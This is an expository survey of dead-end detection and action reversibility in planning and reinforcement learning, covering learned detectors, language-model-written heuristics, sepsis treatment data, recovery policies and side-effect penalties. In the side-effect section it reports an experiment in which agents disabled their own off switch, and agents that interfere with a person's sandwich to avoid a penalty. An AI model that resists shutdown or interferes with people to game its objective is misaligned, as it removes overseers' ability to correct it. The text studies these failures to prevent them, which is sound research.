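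They tried three algorithms for the last step. T-PERFECT looks for the simplest set of features that separates every dead end in the training data from every solvable state. The resulting formula makes no mistakes on that data, but such a set may not exist or may take too long to find. T-SAFE takes one dead end at a time and looks for a combination of features that matches it and no solvable training state. It skips any dead end that has no such combination, so on the training data it may miss dead ends but never labels a solvable state as one. A decision tree is built one question at a time, using the question that best splits the remaining states. This takes seconds instead of minutes or hours, but the tree can both miss dead ends and mislabel solvable states.

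In Spanner, the domain with the one-way corridor and single-use spanners, all three algorithms found the same rule from 74 dead ends and 318 solvable states. A state is a dead end if

loose nuts + spanners left behind > unused spanners anywhere.

With two nuts and three spanners, an agent that walks past one spanner is still safe, because 2 + 1 is not more than 3. If it walks past another, the state is a dead end, because 2 + 2 is more than 3. Subtracting the spanners left behind from both sides gives the familiar counting rule that a state is a dead end when there are more nuts than spanners not left behind. In this domain, the rule provably detects every dead end and raises no false alarms.

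### How the learned rules compare with standard heuristics

Ståhlberg and colleagues tested the rules on new problems, using 500 dead ends and 500 solvable states per domain (only 163 dead ends in Spanner). Recall is the share of dead ends that a detector flags, and precision is the share of flagged states that are dead ends. The three standard heuristics in the table are sound, so their precision is always 100%.

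| Domain | Delete relaxation, recall | *h*<sup>2</sup>, recall | *h*<sup>3</sup>, recall | T-SAFE, precision / recall | Decision tree, precision / recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barman | 88% | 100% | 100% | 97% / 36% | 97% / 99% |
| Childsnack | 58% | 94% | 100% | 100% / 100% | 91% / 98% |
| Hiking | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| NoMystery | 31% | 91% | 100% | 87% / 12% | 65% / 92% |
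| Spanner | 5% | 13% | 31% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| Woodworking | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98% / 100% | 98% / 100% |

T-PERFECT found a formula only for Hiking, Spanner and Woodworking, and its results there match T-SAFE's.

Learning clearly helped in Spanner. The delete relaxation lets one spanner tighten every nut, and *h*<sup>2</sup> and *h*<sup>3</sup> consider too few facts at once to detect that there are too few spanners. In Childsnack, where the planner must save enough gluten-free ingredients for the children who need them, T-SAFE did as well as *h*<sup>3</sup>, which is usually too slow to run during a search.

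In NoMystery, the delivery domain with limited fuel, the learned rules were much worse than *h*<sup>2</sup>. The decision tree found about as many dead ends as *h*<sup>2</sup>, but its precision was 65%, so it also flagged roughly 250 of the 500 solvable states. This is probably because the program ignored all facts that relate three objects, such as the fuel needed for a road between two towns. Even with those facts, counting objects is a poor way to add up fuel over a route.

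Fitting every training state does not guarantee that a learned rule will flag only dead ends. In the Woodworking domain, T-PERFECT's formula classified all 9,436 training states correctly but flagged about 10 of the 500 solvable test states as dead ends. The delete relaxation detects every dead end that the formula does, with no false alarms.

The comparison also leaves out the strongest detectors. For example, Ståhlberg and colleagues didn't test pattern databases of the kind Aidos uses, because these would have been perfect on such small problems. Still, a person can read a short logical formula and try to prove it, as with the Spanner rule. The equally simple rule for Hiking is that a state is a dead end if no hiker is in the same place as a car.

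### Detectors written by language models

A language model can write the rule as a program instead. Pereira and colleagues asked Gemini 3.1 Pro to write one Python heuristic for each of ten domains. The heuristic had to be good enough for hill climbing, which always moves to a state with a lower value and never goes back.

A checker tests each version on small training problems by following every path along which the value keeps falling. If it reaches a non-goal state where no action lowers the value, hill climbing could get stuck there, so the checker sends the state to the model, which writes a new version. If no action is applicable in the state, the feedback also includes a suggestion to give that state the value infinity.

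This test catches every dead end that hill climbing could enter, including those where the agent can still act. The goal can't be reached from a dead end and the heuristic value can't keep falling forever, so any path into one eventually fails the test. The test can miss false alarms, however, because a heuristic that wrongly assigns infinity to a solvable state still passes as long as hill climbing can reach the goal another way. Such errors matter little to an agent that needs only one reliable route.

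The checker also accepts a heuristic on a problem if it finds no fault within 30 seconds, so a heuristic that passes may still be faulty. The heuristics still worked well on test problems that were mostly much larger. Hill climbing got stuck only once in 2,700 test runs, and every other failed run hit the five-minute time limit. It solved an average of 623.3 of the 900 test problems, compared with 298 for a best-first search with FF's heuristic.

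Pereira, Corrêa and colleagues (2026), in *LeanPlan*, replaced such tests with proofs. Their system has GPT-5.6 Sol write a heuristic together with a proof in Lean, a programming language whose core program checks proofs. The proof covers every problem in the domain that meets certain stated assumptions, however large, and it establishes two properties:

- Every goal state has the value 0.
- No action lowers the value by more than the action costs.

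Each action in a plan can therefore lower the value by at most that action's cost. Since the value must reach 0 by the end of the plan, it can't start higher than the plan's total cost. This means the heuristic never overestimates, which is the condition under which A* finds a cheapest plan.

### Does the proof make LeanPlan a sound detector?

A proof that a heuristic never overestimates would also certify the dead ends it detects if the heuristic could return infinity, since such a heuristic can assign infinity only to dead ends. But LeanPlan's heuristics return whole numbers, with 2<sup>40</sup> (about 1.1 trillion) standing in for infinity. For a state with this value, the proof shows only that any plan would cost at least 2<sup>40</sup>. Pereira and colleagues therefore state that their proofs do not certify dead ends. When LeanPlan runs out of states to search, it reports only that it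 found no plan, without claiming that none exists.

For some problems, adding a bound on plan length to the proof would close this gap and make LeanPlan's heuristics sound dead-end detectors. Each action in LeanPlan costs 1. In Spanner, the agent can only move forward, pick up each spanner once and tighten each nut once, so a plan can't have more actions than the total number of places, spanners and nuts. On any realistic problem that total is far below 2<sup>40</sup>, so a state with a heuristic value of 2<sup>40</sup> must be a dead end. This also holds for any problem with at most 40 facts, because there are at most 2<sup>40</sup> states and a shortest plan never visits a state twice.

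The existing proof is enough for a planner that only has to find good plans, because it guarantees that the search won't discard any plan of practical length. LeanPlan's Spanner heuristic contains the same counting rule that Ståhlberg and colleagues' algorithms found. Using this heuristic, LeanPlan solved 72 of 90 test problems, while each of the other planners in the comparison solved 30. Across the ten competition domains, LeanPlan solved 281 of 900 problems, compared with 221 for Scorpion, a leading planner for finding optimal plans. Writing a heuristic and its proof cost an average of $17.30 per domain.

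It is less clear that language models can discover dead-end rules in unfamiliar domains. Of the 13 heuristics, only those for Spanner and Floortile are described as testing for dead ends, and the model may have seen both domains in training. Pereira and colleagues also created three new domains. In one, Cisterns, levelling the water in connected tanks too early can make the goal unreachable, but they mention no test for this in their summary of the Cisterns heuristic.

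### Learning from how things ended

Often the only information available is a record of what happened, with no simulator or list of facts. In 2019, Fatemi introduced a way for agents that explore by trial and error to find dead ends from experience. *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (Fatemi, Killian and colleagues, 2021) adapted it to fixed records, where no further trials are possible.

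The method relies on an unusual reward scheme in which the agent receives −1 for entering a bad ending and 0 for everything else, and later rewards count as much as immediate ones. The total reward is therefore −1 if the agent reaches a bad ending and 0 otherwise. The value of a state is the average total reward under the best possible behaviour, so it equals minus the smallest achievable probability of a bad ending from that state.

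Take a car with four possible states: Home, Start, Skid and Crash. Home and Crash are endings. From Start, driving carefully leads Home with a probability of 90% and to Skid with 10%, while driving fast leads to each with 50%. In Skid, whatever the driver does, the car crashes with a probability of 70% and otherwise keeps skidding for another step. The value *V* of Skid must then satisfy

*V*(Skid) = 0.7 × (−1) + 0.3 × *V*(Skid),

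which gives *V*(Skid) = −1. At Start, driving carefully has a value of 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × (−1) = −0.1, and driving fast has a value of −0.5. The best choice determines the value of the state, so *V*(Start) = −0.1.

Skid is the only dead end and the only state with a value of −1. In general, a state has a value of −1 exactly when it is a dead end. Every attempt from a dead end ends badly, so the average is −1. Conversely, because no total is lower than −1, the average can be −1 only if every attempt ends badly. If this happens even with the best behaviour, the agent can't avoid a bad ending, so the state is a dead end.

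Reinforcement learning usually discounts later rewards, which would break the equivalence. With a discount of 10% per step, a dead end that leads to a crash after 20 steps would have a value of about −0.14, so it would look almost as harmless as Start.

The equivalence also requires that every attempt eventually ends. A truck with too little fuel can load and unload a package forever. It never reaches its goal, but it never receives −1 either, so its value is 0. Detecting such dead ends requires counting running out of time as a bad ending.

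A program can learn these values without knowing the probabilities. For each recorded step, it moves its estimate of the action's value towards the reward that followed plus the value of the next state. The −1 from a crash thus spreads back to the actions that led to it.

To limit risky actions, Fatemi and colleagues require that the probability π(*s*, *a*) of choosing action *a* in state *s* satisfies

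π(*s*, *a*) ≤ 1 + *Q*(*s*, *a*),

where *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the value of taking *a* and then acting as well as possible. If an action leads to a dead end or directly to a bad ending 80% of the time, the agent may choose it at most 20% of the time. The driver may drive fast at most half the time, and carefully at most 90% of the time. This limit works better as a warning than as a complete policy. With only these two options, a driver who obeyed it would have to drive fast at least 10% of the time, although driving carefully every time is safer.

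### Dead ends in intensive care

Fatemi and colleagues applied the method to the records of 19,611 intensive-care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, of whom 1,881 died. The data contain 44 measurements for every four-hour period. There are 25 possible treatments, each combining one of five levels of intravenous fluid with one of five levels of drugs that raise blood pressure.

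One neural network condensed each patient's history into a state. Another estimated the lowest achievable risk of death for each treatment, and a third estimated the highest achievable chance of recovery. Fatemi and colleagues set aside a fifth of the patients (2,660 who survived and 282 who died) for the final test.

In theory, a dead end has a 100% risk of death and no chance of recovery. The estimates were too rough for this test, so the program raised a red flag when the risk of death was at least 25% and the chance of recovery was at most 75%. It also used the median treatment instead of the best one, to avoid relying on extreme estimates. A red flag therefore falls far short of showing that death is unavoidable, and Fatemi and colleagues warn against treating it as a mathematical dead end.

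By this test, 2.7% of the patients who died had entered a dead end up to 48 hours before death, while 0.2% of survivors were wrongly flagged. Because far more patients survived than died, even that low rate produced a substantial share of the flags. If both percentages apply to the whole test group, the program flagged about 8 patients who died and 5 who recovered. Red flags that lasted more than eight hours were more reliable. They appeared in 32.6% of the patients who died and 0.5% of survivors, or about 92 and 13 patients.

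More than 12% of the treatments dying patients received 24 hours before death also raised a red flag. Fatemi and colleagues then compared 77 survivors with 74 patients who died, lining up their records at the first warning. The two groups had looked similar until then, and treatments with better estimated values had been available to both. This suggests that some deaths were avoidable, but this inference relies on the program's own estimates for treatments those patients never received.

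The main difficulty is that nobody knows which patients were in a dead end. Patients who recovered were not, but some who died may not have been either, since another treatment might have worked. The 0.2% therefore includes only false alarms about patients who survived. Decisions to stop treatment also affect the data. Some records end because a patient asked to stop, and if doctors withdraw care from patients they consider beyond help, a program may learn that such patients always die. Fatemi and colleagues had not tested the method on another hospital's data or asked clinicians to review its advice.

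### Warning earlier

Neural networks trained this way often overestimate values. Fatemi and colleagues note that this overestimation reduces false alarms but increases misses, which are usually more dangerous for an agent or a patient.

Killian, Parbhoo and Ghassemi (2023), in *Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning*, tried to correct this. Their program estimates the range of possible outcomes and averages only the worst fraction α of them. It also lowers its estimates for treatments that are rare in the records, because there is little evidence that they are safe. On sepsis patients, it gave warnings 10 hours earlier on average than the original method and increased detection by 20%.

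Part of this gain comes from a looser criterion for flagging states. Driving carefully from Start leads to a crash in 10% of cases. With α = 0.1, the program averages only those cases, so the action gets a value of −1, the same as an action in Skid. With α = 0.5 its value is −0.2, and with α = 1 it is the ordinary average, −0.1. A low α gives people more time to react, but it also causes more unnecessary warnings because the program can no longer distinguish a hopeless state from a merely risky one.

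### Handing over to a recovery policy

An agent that acts on a warning needs to know what to do next. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) train a task policy and a recovery policy that only tries to avoid accidents. Before each action, a separate network estimates how likely an accident would be if the recovery policy took over after that action. If the estimate is too high, the recovery policy chooses the action instead.

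An earlier version of this approach estimated the risk of an accident if the task policy stayed in control. Zhang and colleagues compare this to a learner driver who keeps running off narrow roads, concludes that narrow roads are dangerous, and never learns to use them. With an expert ready to take over, the learner has to avoid only dead ends, the situations from which even the expert couldn't recover.

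They prove that this keeps the agent out of dead ends if outcomes are predictable, the estimates are perfect, and every dead end leads to an accident within a known number of steps *H*. For example, suppose *H* is 10 and the estimate shrinks by 10% for every step until the accident. Every dead end then scores at least 0.9<sup>9</sup>, or about 0.39, while a state from which the recovery policy can avoid accidents forever scores 0. Any threshold between these two scores separates the dead ends from the safe states. Without a limit such as *H*, an accident could be so far off that a dead end would score almost 0.

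In five simulated navigation tasks, the method greatly reduced accidents during training. In one task, an agent trained without safety measures had 12,375 accidents, compared with 408 under the earlier recovery method and 236 under the new one. Agents trained with the new method also earned about 12 times as much reward as those trained with the earlier one, because it interfered less. After training, however, between 1.8% and 9.1% of test runs still ended in an accident, depending on the task.

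The agent also needed many examples of accidents before training began. Half of the 2 million recorded steps came from another agent's training. The other half came from random actions, because the accidents in the first half were too similar to one another. Collecting these examples in a simulator takes only computing time, but few people would let a real robot crash that often.

### Too few examples of failure

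Many datasets contain even fewer failures. In *What Matters in Hierarchical Search for Combinatorial Reasoning Problems?*, Zawalski, Góral and colleagues (2024) trained neural networks on move sequences that solved Sokoban puzzles and used them to guide several search methods. A sequence that reaches the goal never passes through a dead end, so the network that estimated the distance to the goal had no examples from which to learn to rate dead ends badly.

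The share of dead ends among the states searched ranged from 22% with Monte Carlo tree search to 8.9% with a method that plans several moves ahead at a time. Such methods rely less on the distance estimate and more on a network that proposes which position to aim for next. That network had learned to imitate solutions, so it seldom proposed a position that no solution would contain. This approach requires no dead-end labels, but it becomes less reliable on unfamiliar boards. One version did better on familiar puzzles when it planned more moves ahead at a time, but it failed with this setting when the layout changed substantially.

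Correct labels don't guarantee success either. *Can Transformers Learn to Verify During Backtracking Search?* (2026) describes a search that fixes one variable at a time and backs up when it gets stuck. Two neural networks were trained on correctly labelled states to decide when to back up early. At the standard threshold, neither ever did. At other thresholds, they either still never triggered an early backup or cut off branches that contained solutions, so the search solved fewer problems. The paper suggests three causes: one label was much more common than the other, the training states differed from those the search actually reached, and the networks' inputs may not have contained the information they needed.

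When failures are rare in the training data, a program can show them to the network more often. Fatemi and colleagues did this by combining 62 ordinary examples in every batch with two final steps from patients who died. But repeating known failures adds no information about failures missing from the data.

A program's estimates for states and actions that never occur in the data depend on how its developers set it up. Fatemi and colleagues discuss the simplest case, a table with one entry for each action in each state. If every entry starts at −1, the program treats everything it hasn't seen as a dead end, which causes false alarms, while starting at 0 makes it treat everything unseen as safe, which causes misses. A neural network fills these gaps by generalising from similar states, so its errors are harder to predict.

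An agent with an action model can check a learned rule before relying on it, as SixthSense does with its candidate nogoods. An agent without a model can at least start its value estimates at −1 and avoid unfamiliar actions, but then it will never learn which of those actions are safe.

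## What counts as unrecoverable when the goal is not fixed?

Suppose a household robot has to carry a parcel to the front door. On the way it may knock over a vase, and it may lock the back door, to which it has the key. Meanwhile, a resident is about to eat a sandwich. None of this stops the robot from delivering the parcel, so a dead-end detector for that goal would not flag any of it. But if the vase breaks, the robot could not meet a later request to put flowers in it.

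An agent that will get other tasks later needs a broader test than whether it can still reach its current goal. Planning researchers ask whether the agent can undo its action, while researchers who study side effects ask how many options the action has removed. A good test should discourage a robot from breaking a vase, let it lock a door, and give it no reason to take a sandwich away from someone about to eat it.

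### Undoing an action

In *On Reversing Actions* (2007), Eiter, Erdem and Faber look for a sequence of actions that returns an agent to the state it was in before it acted. This differs from ordinary planning because the state to return to is generally not known in advance. In *Undoing the effects of action sequences* (2008), they use the same idea to separate action sequences that an agent can undo from those it cannot.

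An agent that takes only actions it can undo never loses a goal, so nobody has to list its future tasks.

Morak, Chrpa and colleagues (2020), in *On the Reversibility of Actions in Planning*, brought several versions of this idea into one framework:

- An action is **reversible** over a set of states if, from each state in the set where the action is applicable, some further sequence of actions restores that state.
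- It is **uniformly** reversible if the same sequence works for all of them.
- It is **universally** reversible if the set contains every state.

Here are three actions for the back door:

| Action | Precondition | Add list | Delete list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lock | door unlocked, robot has key | door locked | door unlocked |
| Unlock | door locked, robot has key | door unlocked | door locked |
| Slam | door unlocked | door locked | door unlocked |

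Locking replaces "door unlocked" with "door locked", and unlocking reverses this. The robot needs the key to lock the door, so it always has the key to unlock it. Locking is therefore universally and uniformly reversible.

Slamming has the same effect but doesn't require the key. If the key is in the kitchen or the hall, the robot can undo the slam by fetching the key, unlocking the door and putting the key back. But the sequence depends on where the key is, so slamming is reversible but not uniformly reversible. If the key is lost, slamming is irreversible.

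Chrpa, Faber and Morak proved a simple test for this in *Universal and Uniform Action Reversibility* (2021). If an action changes only variables that its precondition mentions, it is universally and uniformly reversible exactly when some reverse plan involves only variables in that precondition. Locking a door passes because its precondition mentions the door and the key, which are all that unlocking involves, but slamming it fails because its precondition leaves out the key.

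They also give a quick test for actions that can never be undone. A program ignores every variable that the action's precondition doesn't mention and looks for a way to undo the action in this simplified problem. If there is none, the full problem has none either. The test immediately shows that breaking the vase can't be undone, because no action turns a broken vase into an intact one.

### Undoing with luck, or for certain

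When actions have several possible outcomes, an agent may need luck to undo them. *Weak and Strong Reversibility of Non-deterministic Actions* (Med, Chrpa and colleagues, 2024) calls an action weakly reversible if the agent has a chance of undoing each of its outcomes, and strongly reversible if the agent is certain to eventually undo whichever outcome occurs.

In their example, an agent airs a room by opening a door and a window. Closing the window may break it, and nothing can mend it, so airing the room is only weakly reversible. If the window can break only in a draught and the door was closed to begin with, the agent can close the door first and then safely close the window, which makes airing the room strongly reversible.

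A coin toss shows why a single rule for undoing an action may not exist. The agent can restore either side by tossing until that side comes up. But it has to remember which side was up before, and a policy based only on the current state doesn't have that information.

### Checking whether an action can be undone

Going through every state in which an action might be applied is impractical for large problems. Daum, Torralba and colleagues, in *Practical Undoability Checking via Contingent Planning* (2016), turn the check into a problem for an existing type of planner, one that can make observations and choose its next action accordingly:

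1. The planner starts just after the action, without knowing which of the possible states it is in.
2. For each fact that the action doesn't affect, the problem description records whether it was true beforehand.
3. The goal is to restore every fact to its earlier value.
4. If the planner finds a plan that works for all the possible states, the action can always be undone.

For the slammed door, such a plan would begin by looking for the key. In one actual result, undoing the action that switches off a satellite's instrument took a plan with 20 ordinary actions and 6 observations, because switching the instrument back on erases its calibration. The satellite then has to turn to a calibration target, and how it does so depends on where it was pointing.

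Daum and colleagues tested 35 benchmark domains, using a slightly looser criterion that accepts any state at least as good as the original. In nine domains, a simple existing test showed that every action met this criterion. The planner found undo plans in four of the others and proved in 17 that many actions had none. Some of these negative results are misleading because the check can include impossible states. In one domain, it rejected many actions that can be undone in every state that can occur.

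Daum and colleagues also applied their check to a model of 35 operations for managing Amazon cloud servers. Earlier researchers had built the model because administrators need to know which commands they can't undo. The earlier researchers' tool had correctly found that every operation could be undone except the one that creates a group of automatically scaled servers. However, it relied on an expert to add missing preconditions and could have overlooked states in which an operation was irreversible. Daum and colleagues' check avoided both problems and took little more time.

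### As hard as planning

In the worst case, deciding whether an action is reversible is as hard as finding a plan. One way to show this is to add a blank state and two actions to any planning problem. "Begin" leads from the blank state to the problem's initial state, and "end" leads from any goal state back to the blank state. The only way to undo "begin" is to solve the problem and then apply "end", so "begin" is reversible exactly when the problem has a plan.

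Reversibility is PSPACE-complete for ordinary actions, and the difficulty changes with the type of problem:

- **Actions with several outcomes.** Med, Morak and colleagues (2025), in *Non-deterministic Action Reversibility*, proved that weak reversibility is PSPACE-complete too. Strong reversibility is complete for exponential time, so no polynomial-time method can decide it in every case.
- **Actions with variables.** Morak, Chrpa and colleagues, in *On Action Reversibility in Lifted Planning* (2026), consider descriptions such as "load any package into any truck". The question is undecidable if an arbitrary logical formula may specify the starting states. With a fixed set of objects, it can require exponential memory. But if one reverse plan must work in every state, the question is only PSPACE-complete, and a single answer covers all packages and trucks.
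- **Tasks made of subtasks.** Med, Yousefi and colleagues, in *Reversibility and Reachability in HTN Planning* (2026), require the agent to restore its list of remaining tasks as well as the state of the world. When the tasks have a fixed order, this is again as hard as planning, which here takes exponential time.

These worst cases matter little for the back door, because its reverse plan has one step. The bigger problem is that an agent can't do much if it is never allowed to act irreversibly.

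### Counting lost options

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the example of an omelette, which nobody can make without breaking eggs. They therefore replace the ban with a penalty. At each step the agent receives

*r* − β *d*(*s*; *s′*),

where *r* is the reward for the task, *s* is the current state, *s′* is a baseline state for comparison, *d* measures how much worse *s* is, and β sets the weight of the penalty. With a suitable β, the penalty outweighs the few seconds saved by walking through a vase but not the value of the omelette.

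The simplest choice of *d* is unreachability, 1 − *R*(*s*; *s′*). Here *R*(*x*; *y*) is the highest achievable average of γ<sup>*N*</sup>, where *N* is the number of steps from *x* to *y* and γ is a discount between 0 and 1. With γ = 1, *R* is the highest probability of ever getting from *x* to *y*. But any irreversible action already brings the maximum penalty of 1, so an agent that has broken an egg gets no further penalty for breaking a hundred vases.

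Relative reachability instead compares how well the agent can reach every possible state *x*:

*d*<sub>RR</sub>(*s*; *s′*) = (1/|*S*|) Σ<sub>*x*</sub> max(*R*(*s′*; *x*) − *R*(*s*; *x*), 0),

where |*S*| is the number of states. Suppose the household has only three features: the vase is intact or broken, the sandwich is there or gone, and the door is locked or unlocked. That makes eight states. With γ = 1, and if the robot can also throw the sandwich away, all eight are reachable at first. Breaking the vase puts the four states with an intact vase out of reach, so the penalty is 4/8, or one half. Locking the door costs nothing if the robot has the key, but slamming it with the key lost also costs one half.

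Attainable utility, which Turner and colleagues introduced in 2019, replaces the states with a set of reward functions, each standing for something the agent might later have to do:

*d*<sub>AU</sub>(*s*; *s′*) = (1/|*F*|) Σ<sub>*f*</sub> |*V<sub>f</sub>*(*s′*) − *V<sub>f</sub>*(*s*)|,

where *F* is the set of functions and *V<sub>f</sub>* is the most reward the agent could collect under *f*. Because this formula uses the absolute difference, it penalises gains as well as losses, so a robot that mended a broken vase would pay for it. But ignoring gains has a drawback too. In one test by Krakovna and colleagues, agents compared with a world in which they had done nothing disabled their own off switch if the penalty covered only losses. They left the switch alone if it covered gains too.

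### What should the agent compare itself with?

The sandwich example shows why the baseline matters. If the baseline is the starting state, the robot receives a penalty of one half when the resident eats the sandwich, even if the robot has done nothing. It can avoid the penalty by hiding the sandwich. Krakovna and colleagues call such behaviour interference.

If the baseline is the state the world would be in if the robot had done nothing since the start, the sandwich is gone in both cases and there is no penalty. But this baseline can make an agent undo its own good work. Suppose a vase on a conveyor belt will fall and break unless the agent takes it off, and the agent earns a reward for doing so. The agent collects the reward and then puts the vase back on the belt, because letting it break brings the world closer to the baseline.

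A third baseline, the stepwise one, is the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing for only the last step. The agent is then penalized once for rescuing the vase, when it earns the reward, and gains nothing by putting it back. To catch delayed damage, the calculation also projects the actual state and the baseline state forward, assuming the agent does nothing more.

Krakovna and colleagues tried these baselines in small grid worlds. In addition to the vase on a belt, they used a sushi restaurant where a customer eats a dish at the end of a belt, and a room where the agent has to push a box aside without trapping it in a corner. These are the results for discounted relative reachability:

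| Baseline | Leaves the sushi alone | Keeps the rescued vase safe | Keeps the box out of the corner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | No | Yes | Yes |
| Doing nothing since the start | Yes | No | Yes |
| Doing nothing for the last step | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The attainable utility measure gave the same pattern. The unreachability measure failed in the box room with every baseline because even the harmless push is irreversible, so it already incurs the maximum penalty.

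The stepwise baseline can also fail, by leaving an agent with no reason to prevent the delayed effects of its own actions. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an agent that opens the front door to go to a shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The stepwise baseline penalizes the agent for the broken vase when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. One step later, the vase would break by default, so the agent has no reason to close the door. A baseline of doing nothing since the start does give it a reason, because the vase would still be standing if the agent had never opened the door.

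The 2020 paper therefore recommends the baseline that made the earlier agent put the vase back on the belt, but its experiments don't include that test. Both cases follow from the same rule, which rewards an agent for cancelling the effects of its actions. The formula doesn't distinguish between closing the door, which prevents an accident, and returning the vase to the belt, which defeats the purpose of the task.

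Doing nothing can also be a poor standard for comparison. If the agent is driving on a winding road, doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash. As the 2018 paper notes, the agent then receives no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway.

### Rewarding the ability to do future tasks

The 2020 method starts from the reason side effects matter, which is that somebody may want something else done afterwards. It gives the agent an extra reward for each state *s*:

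β *D*(*s*) Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *F*(*i*) *V<sub>i</sub>*(*s*).

*F*(*i*) is the probability that the next task will be to reach state *i*, and *V<sub>i</sub>*(*s*) is the average of γ<sup>*N*</sup> for the best route there. *D*(*s*) is 1 if the current task ends in *s* and 1 − γ otherwise. In the experiments, every state was equally likely to be the next goal.

On its own, this reward also leads to interference. Suppose the agent can either keep a sandwich on the table or let somebody eat it. Krakovna and colleagues calculate that, with γ = 0.99, the agent has a reason to keep it there unless future tasks are at least 100 times as likely to need an empty plate as a full one.

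To prevent this, they compare the agent with an imaginary one that has done nothing since the start. The agent gets credit for a future task only when both could have finished it. If the agent needs *n* steps and the imaginary one needs *n′*, the credit is γ<sup>max(*n*, *n′*)</sup>. The imaginary agent lets the sandwich be eaten and can't finish any task that needs it, so the real agent gains nothing by saving it. When outcomes are predictable, this produces the same incentives as relative reachability with the same baseline, and it provably never gives the agent a reason to interfere.

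The table shows the average number of unwanted effects per attempt. In the last two tests, the agent collects coins in a Sokoban maze and should avoid pushing boxes into positions they can't leave.

| Extra reward for | Sushi | Vase in the way | Box | 2 boxes | 3 boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Being able to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
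| Future tasks, with baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| The same, estimated by a neural network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

Rewarding the ability to return protected only the vase. Collecting a coin is irreversible, so the agent lost this reward however it treated the boxes and had no incentive to avoid getting them stuck. The exact future-task method ran out of memory with three boxes. The neural network could handle three, but left about a third of them stuck.

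### Learning what can be undone

These measures compare states across a whole environment, which is practical only in tiny worlds. Other methods learn from experience whether the agent can get back.

*Leave No Trace*, a 2017 method by Eysenbach and colleagues, trains a second policy to return the agent to where it started. The agent learns to estimate how likely this policy is to succeed, and avoids actions that make the estimate too low. This works for the vase and the locked door. But Krakovna and colleagues point out that such a rule would forbid making an omelette, however valuable the omelette. The rule is also a special case of the future-task method, one where the only possible future task is to return to the start. And a low estimate may mean only that the second policy hasn't learned the way back yet.

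In 2021, Grinsztajn and colleagues estimated reversibility from the order in which observations occur. If recordings always show an intact vase before a broken one, breaking it is probably irreversible. Locked and unlocked doors appear in either order, so locking is probably reversible. The method requires neither an action model nor a reward.

The order of events can mislead, however, because it shows whether the world tends to return to a condition, not whether the agent can bring it back. If nobody unlocks the door in the recordings, locking it looks permanent. If somebody makes a new sandwich every day, full and empty plates alternate, so eating looks reversible even though the robot can't make sandwiches.

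More recently, Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, have applied graded labels for reversibility to the software tools that language-model agents use.

### Which differences matter?

A common objection is that almost every action is irreversible in some detail. Walking across a room wears the floor, and unlocking a door doesn't restore the battery charge the robot used to lock it. If the state description includes the time, no state occurs twice, so no action is reversible.

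Comparing the agent with one that did nothing removes some of these details, because time passes for both, but it doesn't remove the scratches on the floor. In the household with yes-or-no features, a permanent scratch rules out half of all states, just as a broken vase does, so relative reachability with equal weights treats the two as equally bad.

Equal weights also make the penalty grow too slowly as damage accumulates. If the robot breaks one vase after another, the first adds one half to the penalty, the second a quarter and the tenth about a thousandth, because each broken vase halves the number of states that remain reachable. The penalty for breaking a hundred vases is therefore only about twice the penalty for breaking one. Attainable utility avoids this if each vase has its own reward function, but somebody has to choose the functions.

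Planning researchers met the same problem in a domain about watching films. Rewinding a film is irreversible because it makes "film rewound" true and no action makes it false again. Yet it does no harm, because the only fact it deletes, that the counter is at zero, is easy to restore. Daum and colleagues therefore use the looser criterion in their tests, which accepts any state that contains all the original facts, even if other facts have become true. Such a state is at least as good as the original if goals and preconditions only ever require facts to be true, but not if a later task needs a film that has not been rewound.

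To answer this objection, somebody has to say which differences matter. Every method above allows for this judgement, even if it treats everything alike by default. The judgement enters through the choice of facts in planning, the weight given to each state in relative reachability, and the probability given to each task in the future-task method. The 2018 and 2020 papers both suggest learning these preferences from human feedback, but neither tests this.

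A robot that does the same kinds of jobs every day can judge a state by how it affects those jobs. *Anticipatory Planning* (2023) describes a planner that adds the expected cost of later tasks to the cost of the current one. In one example, a robot has to clear a block out of the way. A short-sighted planner puts the block in the blue region, where the next task needs space, so the robot has to move it again. The anticipatory planner accepts a slightly higher initial cost to put it somewhere else. Both placements are reversible, so a test of reversibility would not distinguish them.

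If somebody can list the facts that later tasks may need, the delete relaxation can check them all in one run, which takes less computation than counting states. An agent with an action model could run it on the predicted state before acting. If "vase intact" is true now but is not among the facts the relaxation finds reachable, the action would certainly rule out any later task that needs the vase intact. As with the truck's fuel, the check would miss many gradual losses.

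## What can be guaranteed when the agent does not know how the world works?

An agent without an action model can learn what an action does only by trying it or from another source. If the action might be fatal, trying it is risky, and no rule for choosing actions lets the agent test it safely.

### Two worlds that look the same

Suppose an agent will operate a machine for 1,000 steps. The green button gives half a point per press. Nobody has pressed the red button. In one possible world, pressing it breaks the machine, which then gives no points forever. In another, pressing it unlocks the machine, which then gives 1 point per step. The agent cannot tell which of these worlds it is in until it presses red.

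| What the agent does | Points if red breaks the machine | Points if red unlocks it |
|---|---|---|
| Never presses red | 500 | 500 |
| Presses red after 400 steps | 200 | 800 |
| Presses red at once | 0 | 1,000 |

Regret is the difference between the agent's reward and the most it could have earned in the same world, which is 500 points if red breaks the machine and 1,000 if red unlocks it. Pressing red after 400 steps gives a regret of 300 if red breaks the machine and 200 if red unlocks it. The two regrets add up to 500 whenever the agent presses red, or if it never does, so its regret must be at least 250 in one of the worlds. Waiting doesn't help, because the agent learns nothing about red by pressing green. Tossing a coin doesn't help either, because it only averages the rows of the table, and the averaged regrets still add up to 500.

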